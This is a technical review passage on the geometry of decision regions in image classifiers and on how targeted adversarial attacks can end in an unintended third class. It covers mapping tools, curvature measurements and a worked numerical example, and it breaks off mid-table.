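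Liu and colleagues chose small steps because they had seen a path cross decision boundaries repeatedly. When they moved one image along VGG-16's gradient, ResNet-152 misclassified it in four separate intervals of perturbation size. Their plot shows only whether each label was right, so the wrong class may have differed between intervals.

Many distance measurements rely on bisection. Somepalli and colleagues used it in ten random directions around each of 5,000 images, and Paiton and colleagues used it in 100 directions within each set of dimensions they studied. Bisection is a sensible choice when there are so many lines to search, but each result is an upper limit on the distance to the first boundary along that line.

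### Images generated on a boundary

Boundary points found by bisecting between real images may be unlike a classifier's usual inputs, because a blend of two photographs tends to look like a double exposure. In *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019) tried to generate more natural boundary points with DeepDIG, a method that uses autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input).

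To study the boundary between cat and dog, DeepDIG first trains an autoencoder on cat pictures to produce outputs that look like the inputs but that the classifier labels "dog". The loss is the squared difference between input and output plus α times the classifier's loss for "dog", where α sets the balance between the two goals. A second autoencoder then slightly changes these altered pictures so that the classifier labels them "cat" again. This produces a pair of similar-looking pictures on opposite sides of the boundary. DeepDIG then bisects between them until the two class probabilities differ by less than a small threshold, such as 0.0001.

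In the last step, if a midpoint belongs to neither cat nor dog, the algorithm returns "Fail" and produces no boundary point for that pair. This check ensures that the points it does return lie on the decision boundary in the strict sense, to within the threshold, meaning that the classifier labels the final midpoint either cat or dog and scores the other class almost as high. But DeepDIG also discards the cases in which a third region lies between two similar pictures. Recording the label at each failure would take very little extra code and would show which third classes appear and how often.

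Karimi and colleagues recommend running the method in both directions, from cat to dog and from dog to cat, because each direction samples the boundary from a different set of photographs. To measure how convoluted the boundary is, they then draw lines between pairs of boundary points and count how often the label changes along them. The count includes changes to any class, so either a crooked cat–dog boundary or a third class's region can raise it.

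### Flattened maps

Decision boundary maps, which Francisco Rodrigues and colleagues described in 2019, aim to show a few hundred images as a scatter plot, with the decision regions as a coloured background. Such a plot would be easier to read than a stack of slices. The general method is to arrange the images so that similar ones are close together, generate an artificial image for each empty spot, and colour the spot by the label the classifier gives that image.

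Reducing 3,072 dimensions to two loses information. Paiton and colleagues list the main problems with projections: different images can end up at the same point, distances change, and points on the plot can't be mapped exactly back to input space. A plot may therefore show distant regions as touching, or place touching regions at opposite edges.

*DeepView* (Schulz, Hinder and Hammer, 2019) reduces the damage by using the classifier's predictions to help measure how similar two images are. Its distance between two images combines the ordinary difference in pixels with the changes in predicted class probabilities along the straight line between them. The UMAP algorithm turns these distances into positions on the page. To colour the background, DeepView constructs an image for each grid point by averaging reference images, with more weight on those closer to that point on the page, and then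 classifies the constructed image.

Schulz and colleagues tested the method on 300 CIFAR-10 test images and a 20-layer ResNet. They could guess the network's label for an image from its five nearest neighbours on the page 96.3% of the time. With UMAP and pixel distances alone, they succeeded only 18.3% of the time, not much better than the 10% expected from blind guessing. They also mapped images to the page and back, and checked whether the network's label stayed the same. It did for 99.5% of the images used to build the return map but only 83.3% of held-out images, so away from the data the background is wrong for roughly one image in six. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of simple pictures of clothing, the held-out figure was 95.0%.

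The researchers also added an adversarial picture of a ship, which the network labelled "car". On the map it sat in a small pocket of the car region, surrounded by the ship region. They generated images at several spots across the pocket, and the labels went from ship to car and back to ship, although all the images looked like ordinary ships. The labels are genuine because the network classified each generated image, but the pocket's shape and its place among the neighbouring regions are less certain. For the same reason, a third colour between two classes on such a map shows that some input gets the third label, but not that an attacker moving between the two classes would pass through the third.

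Computing the distances is the slowest step. It took about 90 seconds on a desktop computer for a map of 600 Fashion-MNIST images. Without shortcuts, the time grows with the square of the number of images, so ten times as many images take about a hundred times as long.

### Exact maps

Every method so far relies on samples, but for many networks a computer can find all the regions on a plane without sampling. The key is an operation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as the same neurons stay positive, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula. Input space therefore splits into flat-sided pieces, and on each piece every logit is a linear function of the pixels. (These pieces are not decision regions. A decision region can include thousands of them, and one piece can contain several classes.)

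*SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes a tool that finds the pieces on a chosen polygon, one layer at a time. It computes each neuron's value at the polygon's corners. If a neuron's value is positive at some corners and negative at others, the tool cuts the polygon along the line where that value is zero. For example, if the value is −1 at one corner and 3 at the next, the cut meets that edge a quarter of the way along. The tool keeps cutting until no neuron in the layer changes sign within any polygon, and then does the same for the next layer.

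The logits at the corners of each piece then determine the labels everywhere else in it. Suppose cat has the highest logit at every corner. The network maps straight lines within the piece to straight lines in logit space, and the region of logit space where cat is highest is convex, so the network must label the whole piece as cat. This rules out a third class hidden inside the piece, which testing a grid of points cannot do.

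If the corners have different labels, solving a few linear equations locates the boundaries. Checking only the corners can miss a third class between them. For example, if an edge follows the earlier line from logits (cat, dog, frog) of (5, 1, 4) to (1, 5, 4), its ends are cat and dog, but frog has the highest logit from 25% to 75% of the way along. An exact method finds that stretch even if the whole edge is shorter than the gap between two grid points.

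Sotoudeh and Thakur applied the tool to a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions and has five possible outputs. Mapping each of eight slices took 10 to 13 seconds, and each slice contained about 31,000 to 39,000 pieces. DeepPoly, which computes guaranteed but approximate results, took 127 to 153 seconds at its finest setting and still left the boundaries blurred. The exact maps revealed pockets where the network advised "strong left" or "strong right" inside areas of weaker turns. A coarse grid might have missed these pockets, and a pilot near one could get a markedly different instruction after a tiny change in position.

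The number of cuts can grow exponentially in the worst case, though Sotoudeh and Thakur didn't see this in practice. For three image classifiers, mapping 100 lines took from 21 seconds for the smallest to about ten minutes for the largest. The results are exact except for rounding errors, which can move the corners slightly, so anyone who needs certainty has to confirm them with higher-precision arithmetic.

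*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to larger networks. The tool computes where all the neurons' zero lines cross within a polygon, treats the crossings as a graph, and traces the pieces as closed loops in it. With n lines, the number of pieces grows at most with the square of n. In a test on a single-layer network with 1,000 neurons and 8,002 inputs, the tool found 132,569 pieces in 134 seconds. On a VGG-16 with 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 pieces.

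They also mapped a five-layer network that distinguishes tabby cats from Egyptian cats. Three slices contained 60,000 to 120,000 pieces and took 5 to 14 minutes each to map. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) points out that the boundary between the two breeds is a single flat surface in the last layer, which the four earlier layers fold many times.

Both tools work only on piecewise-linear networks. Nearly all the leading image classifiers in a standard software library met this requirement in 2021, according to Sotoudeh and Thakur. A vision transformer with standard attention layers does not meet it. SplineCam can in principle handle max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood, but Humayun and colleagues replaced it with average pooling for their VGG tests, so those maps describe a modified network.

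The remaining limit is that each map covers only a two-dimensional slice. Humayun and colleagues suggest that a single slice around an image may be enough, because the average size of the pieces varied about ten times less between slices than the size of individual pieces did within a slice. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because averages nearly always vary less than the individual values behind them. It also concerns only the sizes of the pieces, not their classes. A third class can be absent from one slice and present in another, and *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* still lists efficient maps of higher-dimensional slices as future work.

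### The methods compared

| Method | What it guarantees | What it misses | Can it reveal a third class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-section on a grid | The label at each grid point | Thin regions between points; everything off the plane | Yes, if the class reaches a grid point |
| Small steps along a line | The label at each step | Regions narrower than a step; everything off the line | Yes, and where it lies along the line |
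| Bisection | One change of label, located very precisely | Other crossings, possibly including the nearest | Only if a midpoint lands in it |
| DeepDIG | A near-tie between two chosen classes, if the search succeeds | Boundaries with all other classes | Only as a "Fail", without the class's name |
| DeepView and decision boundary maps | The label of the image generated for each spot | True distances and neighbours | Yes, but its position may be an artefact |
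| SyReNN and SplineCam | All regions on the chosen plane, up to rounding | Everything off the plane; networks that are not piecewise linear | Yes, and they can also rule one out on that plane |

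## What do the regions around an ordinary image look like?

A cross-section may show several separate patches of "cat", but these patches may still be connected outside the plane. If they aren't, the cat class consists of many separate regions with other classes between them, and an attack could end in a third class almost anywhere. If they are connected, the cat class is one large region, and it matters more how far a given picture is from the border and which classes lie on the other side.

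### One region or many

A region is connected if a continuous path inside it links any two of its points. Fawzi and colleagues searched for such paths in 2017 and published a revised account in 2018 as *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*. Their algorithm starts with two images that a network gives the same label, say "puma":

1. Average the two images, pixel by pixel, to get their midpoint.
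2. If the network doesn't label the midpoint "puma", make the smallest change to it that restores the label.
3. Draw a straight segment from the midpoint to each image, and test closely spaced points along both segments. The spacing was about a ten-thousandth of the distance between the original images.
4. If any test point has another label, repeat the procedure on each segment.

They ran three tests on CaffeNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet, with 1,000 pairs of images in each. One image in every pair was an ordinary photograph. Depending on the test, the other was a photograph with the same label, a photograph of something else that a targeted attack had pushed into the class, or random noise pushed into the class in the same way. The algorithm found a path for every pair, and results on GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 were similar.

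The paths were also almost straight. They had ten intermediate points on average and were about 0.01% longer than the direct line. A path that much longer can stray from the line by at most 0.7% of the line's length.

The straight line between two images with the same label can cross four other regions even if both images lie in one connected region, just as a straight walk between the tips of a horseshoe-shaped country leaves the country. The way around might be long on a map, but input space has thousands of directions in which to step aside, and a very small detour was usually enough to avoid the other regions. Those regions therefore tend to have an edge very close to the line.

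Class regions are not convex. A random mixture of two images from the same region stayed in that region about 80% of the time on three ImageNet networks, while mixtures of five or more images usually left it. The 80% refers to single mixtures, so the line between two images can have most of its points in the right class and still cross several others. *Neural Expansion* (2026) gives examples from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Some straight lines from a training image of a 6 to a test image of a 6 stay in one region, while others change class several times.

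How often this happens depends on the network's training. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, trained three network designs on CIFAR-10 with various learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of weight decay, and counted the regions along lines between random training images. Networks with more regions tended to have larger gaps between training and test error, with a correlation of 0.98 for each design and 0.93 across all three. The count includes repeat visits to the same class, so it doesn't give the number of third classes.

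Fawzi and colleagues' test is strong evidence, but not proof, that regions are connected. They concede that a boundary could cross the path between two neighbouring test points. The test would also have missed a small, separate "puma" region that contained none of the sampled images.

Newer networks give the same result. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, by Swaminathan and Akgün, uses the same path construction to build closed loops of four paths each. They completed and filled 1,000 loops on each of six ImageNet classifiers, including two transformers, although in 61 cases they had to swap images or rerun a missing output.

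Swaminathan and Akgün also compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100. They could fill all 2,000 loops on the trained networks, but 643 of the 1,520 on the untrained ones were still unresolved when the search reached its limit. Training may therefore make regions simpler, but an unresolved search doesn't prove that there is a hole. The comparison is also imperfect because an untrained network gives nearly every input the same label, so they had to adjust its scores before it had several regions to test.

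### The shape of the border

Curvature measures how sharply a boundary bends. At the boundary point closest to an image, the boundary has a curvature in each direction v that runs along it. The plane that contains v and the line back to the image cuts the boundary in a curve, and the curvature in direction v is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits this curve there. It is positive if the boundary curls around the image in that direction, negative if it bends away, and zero if it is flat.

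Let F be the wrong class's logit minus the source class's, with gradient ∇F and matrix of second derivatives H. The curvature in the direction v is then vᵀHv / (‖v‖²‖∇F‖).

For example, suppose the nearest boundary point is 1 unit away, and an attacker moves at 60 degrees to the shortest route. If the boundary is flat, the attacker reaches it after 2 units. If it curls around the image in an arc of radius 2, a curvature of +0.5, the attacker reaches it after 1.3 units. If it bends away from the image in an arc of the same radius, the attacker never reaches it.

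Fawzi and colleagues measured curvature near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on two small convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN. In most directions the boundary was almost flat. The rest were curved one way or the other, with a bias towards negative curvature. (The text of the 2017 version and one of its tables disagree about the sign, but Paiton and colleagues' later measurements for ordinarily trained networks also lean negative.)

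Different images also shared many of the curved directions. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions around 100 training images, extracted the 200 most common ones, and found that the boundary was also unusually curved in the leading ones near images they had not used. They then measured how much of various changes to an image lay within these 200 directions:

| Change to the image | Share of its length, LeNet | Share of its length, NiN |
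|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Lengths combine as in Pythagoras's theorem, so the shares must be squared before they are added. The 200 directions make up 6.5% of the 3,072 dimensions. They contain about 6% of the squared length of random noise, compared with 41% for an adversarial perturbation on LeNet and 36% on NiN. Attacks are therefore concentrated in these directions, though more than half of each perturbation's squared length lies outside them. The difference between two photographs has only about 1% of its squared length there, which helps explain why a straight line from one image to another so often stays in the same class.

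Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, linked the curved directions to particular classes. For each class, they computed the average curvature of its boundary with neighbouring classes and found the most curved directions. Moving an image far enough along a positively curved direction, either forwards or backwards, pushed it into the class. Negatively curved directions pushed images out of the class, and flat ones had little effect. On NiN, adding a faint diamond pattern to a picture of a deer changed its classification to frog, and the same pattern worked on other images.

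This suggests one way a perturbed image can land in a third class. Jetley and colleagues found that a class's score is roughly the sum of one part that depends on movement along such a direction and another that depends on everything else. If an attack tries to turn a cat picture into "dog" but its perturbation also contains some of the frog pattern, the frog score should rise by about as much as it would for any other picture. They didn't test this with targeted attacks. They also found that networks rely on the same directions for their ordinary accuracy, so a developer can't remove a network's sensitivity to them without making it less accurate.

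The early curvature figures may be inaccurate. Paiton and colleagues tested published formulas on spheres, where the correct curvature is 1 divided by the radius. One formula, from a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli, was often wrong by orders of magnitude, and Fawzi and colleagues' papers print a formula of the same form. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier studies may still have computed the right values for their own cases. Using a formula that passed the sphere test, they also found more curvature in adversarial directions than in random ones, so the main pattern doesn't depend on the disputed formula.

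### How many ways out

Szegedy and colleagues thought that adversarial examples might lie in isolated pockets, too rare to turn up by chance. Fawzi and colleagues' test with attacked images is evidence against isolation. If a picture of a teapot that a network labels "puma" were in an isolated pocket, no path inside the puma region could link it to a photograph of a real puma, but the test found paths of this kind. A thin channel could still link a pocket to the main region, so researchers also need to know how wide the wrong regions are near an image.

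*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measures this width by counting mutually perpendicular directions that all lead to a wrong label. The method assumes that the loss is nearly linear around the image. Suppose a flat boundary is a distance D away and the attacker may move a distance ε. A direction reaches the boundary if the cosine of its angle to the shortest route is at least D/ε. For mutually perpendicular directions, the squares of these cosines add up to at most 1, so at most (ε/D)² of them can reach the boundary. With D = 1 and ε = 5, the maximum is 25.

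In an experiment with two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, an average of 44 orthogonal directions fooled the first network within an L2 limit of 5, and about 25 of these also fooled the second. Random combinations of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time, so the space between them was adversarial too. Convolutional networks had far fewer, with about 15 directions that fooled the first network and 2 that also fooled the second.

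Paiton and colleagues found a flaw in this count. Tramèr and colleagues clipped the pixel values back into the valid range after choosing their directions, which changed the angles between them. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions was still exactly perpendicular. The count therefore doesn't give a true dimension, although the high success rate of random combinations is still evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in narrow pockets.

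Their own search built the pixel limits into the optimisation:

1. Find the shortest valid change that makes the network mislabel the image.
2. Find the shortest valid change that does so and is perpendicular to the first.
3. Continue, keeping each new change perpendicular to all earlier ones.

They did this for 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and stopped after finding 50 directions for each image. They then chose 100 random directions within each subspace spanned by the changes and used bisection to find the boundary along each direction.

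The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as the number of dimensions increased, with most of the growth in the first few. On an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a step of L2 length 0.25 changed the label of 98 of the 100 images along the first direction and 89 along the tenth. At 0.5, the usual benchmark limit, a step along any of the first ten directions changed the label of every image. The boundary was usually close between these directions too, though in a few cases it was much farther away.

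This search can't produce 50 directions if the boundaries are flat. With one flat boundary, the first direction points straight at it, and any direction perpendicular to that runs parallel to the boundary. Nine flat boundaries, one for each wrong class in CIFAR-10, would allow at most nine directions. So either some boundaries curve around the image, or the network has more than one boundary with the same class nearby. This is consistent with the mostly flat boundary that Fawzi and colleagues described, because 50 directions are under 2% of the total.

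Adversarial training moved the boundary much farther from the images. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, a step of 0.5 along the first direction changed the label of only 28 images, and a step of 2 changed 97, a result the ordinary network reached at about one-eighth of that distance. The boundary was also flatter, both near the adversarial images and between pairs of test images. The training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the network's architecture did.

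The size of the subspaces depends on the kind of image. On MNIST, the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images. Paiton and colleagues think this is because most pixels in digit images are pure black or white, already at the limits of the valid range, which leaves less room to change them.

### Which classes lie across the border

If all 50 directions around a cat picture led to "dog", there would be no third class nearby. Paiton and colleagues recorded the wrong label in each direction. For each source class, they then computed the entropy of these labels, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of each wrong label. Entropy is zero if all the labels are the same and highest if all nine wrong classes are equally common.

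They did this for the ResNet-50 and for a larger network, a WideResNet, each with ordinary and adversarial training:

| Source class | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarial | WideResNet, ordinary | WideResNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.70 | 1.81 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| Car | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.47 | 1.44 |
| Bird | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| Cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
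| Deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Dog | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Frog | 1.12 | 1.51 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| Horse | 1.63 | 1.78 | 1.65 | 1.95 |
| Ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| Truck | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.79 |

On the ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes and lowered it for bird and ship. The entropy for cat rose from 1.56 to 1.97. This is equivalent to going from 4.8 equally common wrong classes to 7.2 if the entropy uses natural logarithms, or from about 3 to 4 if it uses base-2 logarithms.

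Every source class therefore had several wrong classes nearby, even without adversarial training. Whichever target an attacker chooses, other classes usually lie within a similar distance. But the figures pool ten pictures per class, so a single picture may have fewer nearby wrong classes than its class as a whole.

The effect of adversarial training is less certain. It raised the average entropy over all classes from 1.52 to 1.70 on the ResNet-50, but only from 1.59 to 1.66 on the WideResNet, where entropy rose for only six classes and fell from 1.53 to 1.41 for cats. Paiton and colleagues trained each network only once. The 50 directions also reach much farther from the image on an adversarially trained network, where the changes become visible from about the twentieth direction, and the wider search alone may explain why more classes are found.

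A more varied neighbourhood does not mean that more attacks end in a third class, because an attacker with a fixed limit on perturbation size can reach fewer of the neighbouring classes when the boundaries are farther away. Paiton and colleagues' search was also untargeted, so it shows which classes are close but not which of them an attack aimed at "dog" would enter.

### Why the border is so close

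The most common explanation of adversarial examples starts from the fact that natural images fill very little of input space. Researchers often model them as lying on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) emphasizes the manifold's codimension, which is d − k for a k-dimensional manifold in a d-dimensional space. The network learns from the training images how to label points on the manifold, but it can still make mistakes in the many directions that lead off it.

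Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested this on two concentric circles with radii of 1 and 3, one for each class. A boundary halfway between the circles would be 1 unit from both. They trained networks on 1,000 points from each circle, with the circles placed in spaces of more and more dimensions. The networks became steadily easier to attack as the number of dimensions grew.

They also measured the angle between each perturbation and the directions perpendicular to the circle. At codimension 1, where the circles lie in a plane, 88% of the perturbations were within 10 degrees of perpendicular, whereas 11% would be expected for random directions. At codimension 500 the figure was 93%, but that is not evidence that perturbations are perpendicular more often than chance, because almost every random direction in such a space is also within 10 degrees.

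High codimension makes mistakes possible but not inevitable. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, labelled almost all of the same attacked points correctly. The account also doesn't predict which wrong class an input will reach. The training images don't determine the labels just off the surface, so in a network with many classes, any class could occupy that space.

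Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, give a more specific picture, mainly for two classes. They treat images as points on a horizontal sheet, with cats and guacamole mixed together. A network could separate the two with vertical walls, but Shamir and colleagues argue that training instead pulls the decision boundary close to the whole sheet. Training then makes shallow dimples in the boundary, so that it passes just below the cats and just above the guacamole. An attacker only has to push a cat image down a short distance to cross the boundary. This explains why the change is so small and why it looks like noise rather than guacamole.

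The picture fits the evidence that decision regions are connected. The space below the boundary is one large region that the classifier labels "guacamole". Most images in it look nothing like guacamole, so a path within the region could easily link an attacked cat image to a real photograph of guacamole.

To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues used autoencoders to approximate the surface, then confined attacks to that surface. On CIFAR-10, these attacks needed 6.2 times the distance of unrestricted ones, and they produced meaningful changes, such as colouring a plane and shortening its wings to turn it into a bird. Attacks confined to the directions off the surface needed only 1% more distance than unrestricted ones. On MNIST and ImageNet respectively, attacks on the surface needed 3.6 and 5.7 times the unrestricted distance, and attacks off it needed 3% and 2% more.

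On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the part of an unrestricted perturbation that lay along the surface was about as large as it would be for random noise, so the results don't show that attacks leave the surface any more than random noise does. The surface was also only a rough approximation, because Shamir and colleagues trained the autoencoder for each of these datasets on just two classes.

Shamir and colleagues' account of adversarial training agrees only partly with Paiton and colleagues' measurements. Shamir and colleagues say that the training deepens the dimples, which would explain why the boundary moves away from the images. But they also expect deeper dimples to make the boundary turn more sharply, whereas Paiton and colleagues found flatter boundaries both near adversarial images and between test images. The sharp turns could be somewhere that Paiton and colleagues didn't measure, but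 for now this part of the model lacks support.

For networks with many classes, Shamir and colleagues say that the off-surface directions of any two boundaries are roughly perpendicular. If so, pushing a cat picture towards "dog" would leave its margin over "frog" almost unchanged. But both margins include the cat logit, which should bring the directions closer together. Suppose each class's logit responds to its own direction, these directions are perpendicular to each other, and all the logits respond equally strongly. The shortest push towards "dog" then raises the dog logit and lowers the cat logit by the same amount. The frog logit stays the same, so cat's lead over frog shrinks half as fast as its lead over dog. The two boundary directions are therefore 60 degrees apart instead of 90. If cat starts 4 ahead of dog and 1 ahead of frog, this push turns the picture into a "frog", and the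 push must continue half as far again to turn it into a "dog".

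## How can an attack on one model end in a third class?

A push towards "dog" raises the dog logit of a cat picture, but it may raise the frog logit faster. An example with two input values and three classes is small enough to check by hand. The source class is A, the target is B, the third class is C, and the logits at the input (x₁, x₂) are:

- A = 1
- B = x₁
- C = 1.5x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.4

The clean input is (0, 0). Its logits are 1, 0 and −0.4, so its label is A.

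### Where the three regions lie

C has the lowest logit at the clean input, but its region is closer than B's. C's logit is 1.4 below A's. The difference C − A grows fastest in the direction (1.5, −2), at a rate of √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 per unit, so the boundary between A and C is 1.4 / 2.5 = 0.56 away. B's logit is only 1 below A's, but the difference B − A grows by just 1 per unit of x₁. The nearest tie between A and B is therefore 1 unit away, at (1, 0).

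The attacker can't reach B at that tie, because C's logit at (1, 0) is 1.1, higher than both A's and B's. An input belongs to B only if B's logit is at least as large as A's, which requires x₁ ≥ 1, and at least as large as C's, which requires x₂ ≥ 0.25x₁ − 0.2. Together these conditions require x₂ ≥ 0.05. The nearest point of B's region is therefore (1, 0.05), about 1.001 from the clean input, where all three logits equal 1. Below this triple junction, C's region covers the line where A and B tie, including the part nearest the clean input.

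The nearest point of a target region can be a triple junction because the target class has to outscore every other class at once. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, show how to find the shortest attack within a piece of input space where a ReLU network is linear. They solve a separate problem for each wrong class and keep the shortest answer if the attack is untargeted, but solve a single problem with all the conditions if it is targeted. In the example, the untargeted answer is the C boundary at 0.56 and the targeted answer is the triple junction. An attacker who leaves out the condition on C gets (1, 0) and lands in the third class.

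### Two steps that miss

Suppose the attacker may change the input by a length of at most 1.118. That is more than enough to reach B, but two sensible single steps of that length both fail:

| Input | How the attacker got there | A | B | C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.118, 0) | Gradient of B − A | 1 | 1.118 | 1.277 | C |
| (0.974, 0.548) | Gradient of the log-probability of B | 1 | 0.974 | −0.035 | A |
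| (1.1, 0.2) | Chosen by hand | 1 | 1.1 | 0.85 | B |

B − A is x₁ − 1, so its gradient is (1, 0) and the first step changes only x₁. This step raises B above A, but C rises faster, by 1.5 per unit of x₁ compared with 1 for B. Along this line the label is A until x₁ reaches 0.933 and C from there on, so no step length would reach B's region.

The other step needs a short derivation. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is minus the log-probability of the desired class. For a target t it is J = −zₜ + log Σ exp(zₘ), where the sum runs over all classes. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, work out its gradient as follows:

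1. Differentiate both terms. The first gives −∇zₜ, and the second gives Σ pₘ∇zₘ, where pₘ is the softmax probability of class m.
2. The probabilities add up to 1, so −∇zₜ is the same as −Σ pₘ∇zₜ.
3. Combine the two sums: ∇J = Σ pₘ(∇zₘ − ∇zₜ). The term for the target itself is zero.

The attacker moves against this gradient, in the direction Σ pₘ(∇zₜ − ∇zₘ). This is a weighted sum with one direction for each rival class. Each direction raises the target's score relative to that rival's, and its weight is the rival's current probability. At the clean input, A has a probability of 0.6194 and a direction of (1, 0), while C has a probability of 0.1527 and a direction of (−0.5, 2). The sum is 0.6194 × (1, 0) + 0.1527 × (−0.5, 2), or about (0.543, 0.305). Scaled to a length of 1.118, it leads to (0.974, 0.548).

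This step avoids C, but too much of its length is along x₂, which doesn't help B overtake A. B's score ends up 0.026 below A's. A step of length 1.148 in the same direction would have reached the target.

### Cross-entropy and the margin loss

Carlini and Wagner instead use a margin loss, which is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. Its gradient involves only the target and the other class with the highest logit. At the clean input that class is A, so the loss gives the direction (1, 0), and the step lands in C. C's logit doesn't affect the direction until it exceeds A's.

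Cross-entropy looks safer here, but mainly because the classifier in the example has low confidence. Ozbulak and colleagues divide an attack into three zones. At the start, the network usually gives the source class a probability of at least 0.9, so nearly all the weight in the mixture is on the push past the source. In the middle, no class reaches 0.9, and several rival classes can affect the gradient. At the end, the target has a probability of at least 0.9 and the gradient fades to zero.

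Multiplying all three logits in the example by 10 leaves the regions unchanged, but raises A's probability to 0.99995 and lowers C's to below one in a million. The cross-entropy direction is then almost exactly (1, 0), and a single step of 1.118 lands in C. So for a confidently classified image, neither loss provides any real indication at the start of the search that it could end in a third class.

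Ozbulak and colleagues also compared how fast attacks with different losses reach the target. They ran 1,000 targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet pictures and made every step the same size. On average, attacks using cross-entropy took 55 steps to change the label to the target, those that only raised the target's logit took 80, and those using the margin loss took 95. The slowest method, at 116 steps, kept only the sign of each component of the cross-entropy gradient, as the usual L∞ attacks do. When the step sizes were not equalized, the sign method looked fastest because its steps were larger; it took 80 steps, while the others took at least 114.

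Carlini and Wagner had reached the opposite conclusion about cross-entropy. In one comparison on MNIST, attacks using cross-entropy needed an average L2 change of 4.35, while those using the margin loss needed 3.47, and both always succeeded. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the attacks were set up. Carlini and Wagner's attack adds the loss to a penalty on distance, with a constant to balance the two. They found that no single constant suits cross-entropy throughout a search because its gradient grows so much. Ozbulak and colleagues rescaled every step, which removes that problem.

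Neither the margin loss nor cross-entropy is best for every model. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that the margin loss is more reliable on average in untargeted attacks, but that cross-entropy sometimes works better. Switching from one to the other within a run lowered a model's accuracy under attack by about one more percentage point.

### What repeated steps can correct

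A search that takes many steps computes a new gradient at each point, so it can change direction if it reaches the third class. After the step that landed at (1.118, 0), C is the strongest rival, so the margin loss gives the gradient of B − C, which is (−0.5, 2). A second step of length 0.2 in that direction leads to about (1.07, 0.19), where the logits for A, B and C are 1, 1.07 and 0.82. The label is now B, and the input is only 1.09 from where it started. Any length between about 0.08 and 0.48 would have worked for the second step.

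If the attacker keeps taking small steps, the search settles at about (1.11, 0.13), where B leads both A and C by 0.11, the largest lead possible within the limit.

Repeated cross-entropy steps do worse in the original example. They settle at about (0.93, 0.62), still in A, because the attack can keep raising B's probability by lowering C's, long after C has stopped being a likely prediction. They reach B only if the limit is at least 1.21, which is more than the single step needed. Multiplying the logits by 10 makes the classifier more confident but leaves the three regions unchanged, and the steps then settle at about (1.09, 0.23), well inside B. The classifier's confidence alone can therefore determine whether the attack reaches B.

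In *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019) study attackers who see only the classifier's label and so have no gradient to follow. Random noise almost never turns a picture into a chosen class, so their search starts from a real image of the target class. It moves in a straight line towards the original picture until it reaches the edge of the target region, then follows that edge to get closer to the original.

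In the example, (2, 1) is in B. The line from there to the clean input at (0, 0) leaves B's region at (1, 0.5), which is 1.118 from the clean input, and the search can then move down the boundary to the triple junction. This search can't end in a third class as long as it keeps only points with the target label. But it may end too far from the clean input, especially if the line between the two images crosses several other regions.

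### When a targeted search still ends elsewhere

The example's first step failed because one direction raised both B and C. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes something similar in a network that sorts radio signals into 24 types of modulation. It gives results for each possible target. Attacks that used a single perturbation for many different signals pushed the network's answers towards a small set of classes, mostly one type of amplitude modulation, whatever the target. Attacks fitted to each signal did much better, although some targets remained harder than others.

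This is close to what we would expect from the example. An attack computed without access to the individual signal cannot correct its direction when another class overtakes the target, so the input lands in the class whose score rises fastest under the shared perturbation.

Following a gradient can also fail to change which of two classes scores higher, because steps that lower the source class's score can lower the runner-up's too. Han and Rubinstein (2017) show this in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, set so that each training example influences only its close neighbours. Han and Rubinstein don't track the remaining classes, but one whose score fell more slowly could overtake both. Their remedy is to follow the gradient of the ratio of the two scores.

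Even a direction that does lead to the target can fail if the step is too long. Along the direction (1, 0.1) in the example, the input enters B's region after 1.005 units. But C is still gaining on B, and it takes over after 1.34 units. A step of 1.2 hits the target and a step of 1.5 overshoots it:

| Distance along (1, 0.1) | Label |
|---|---|
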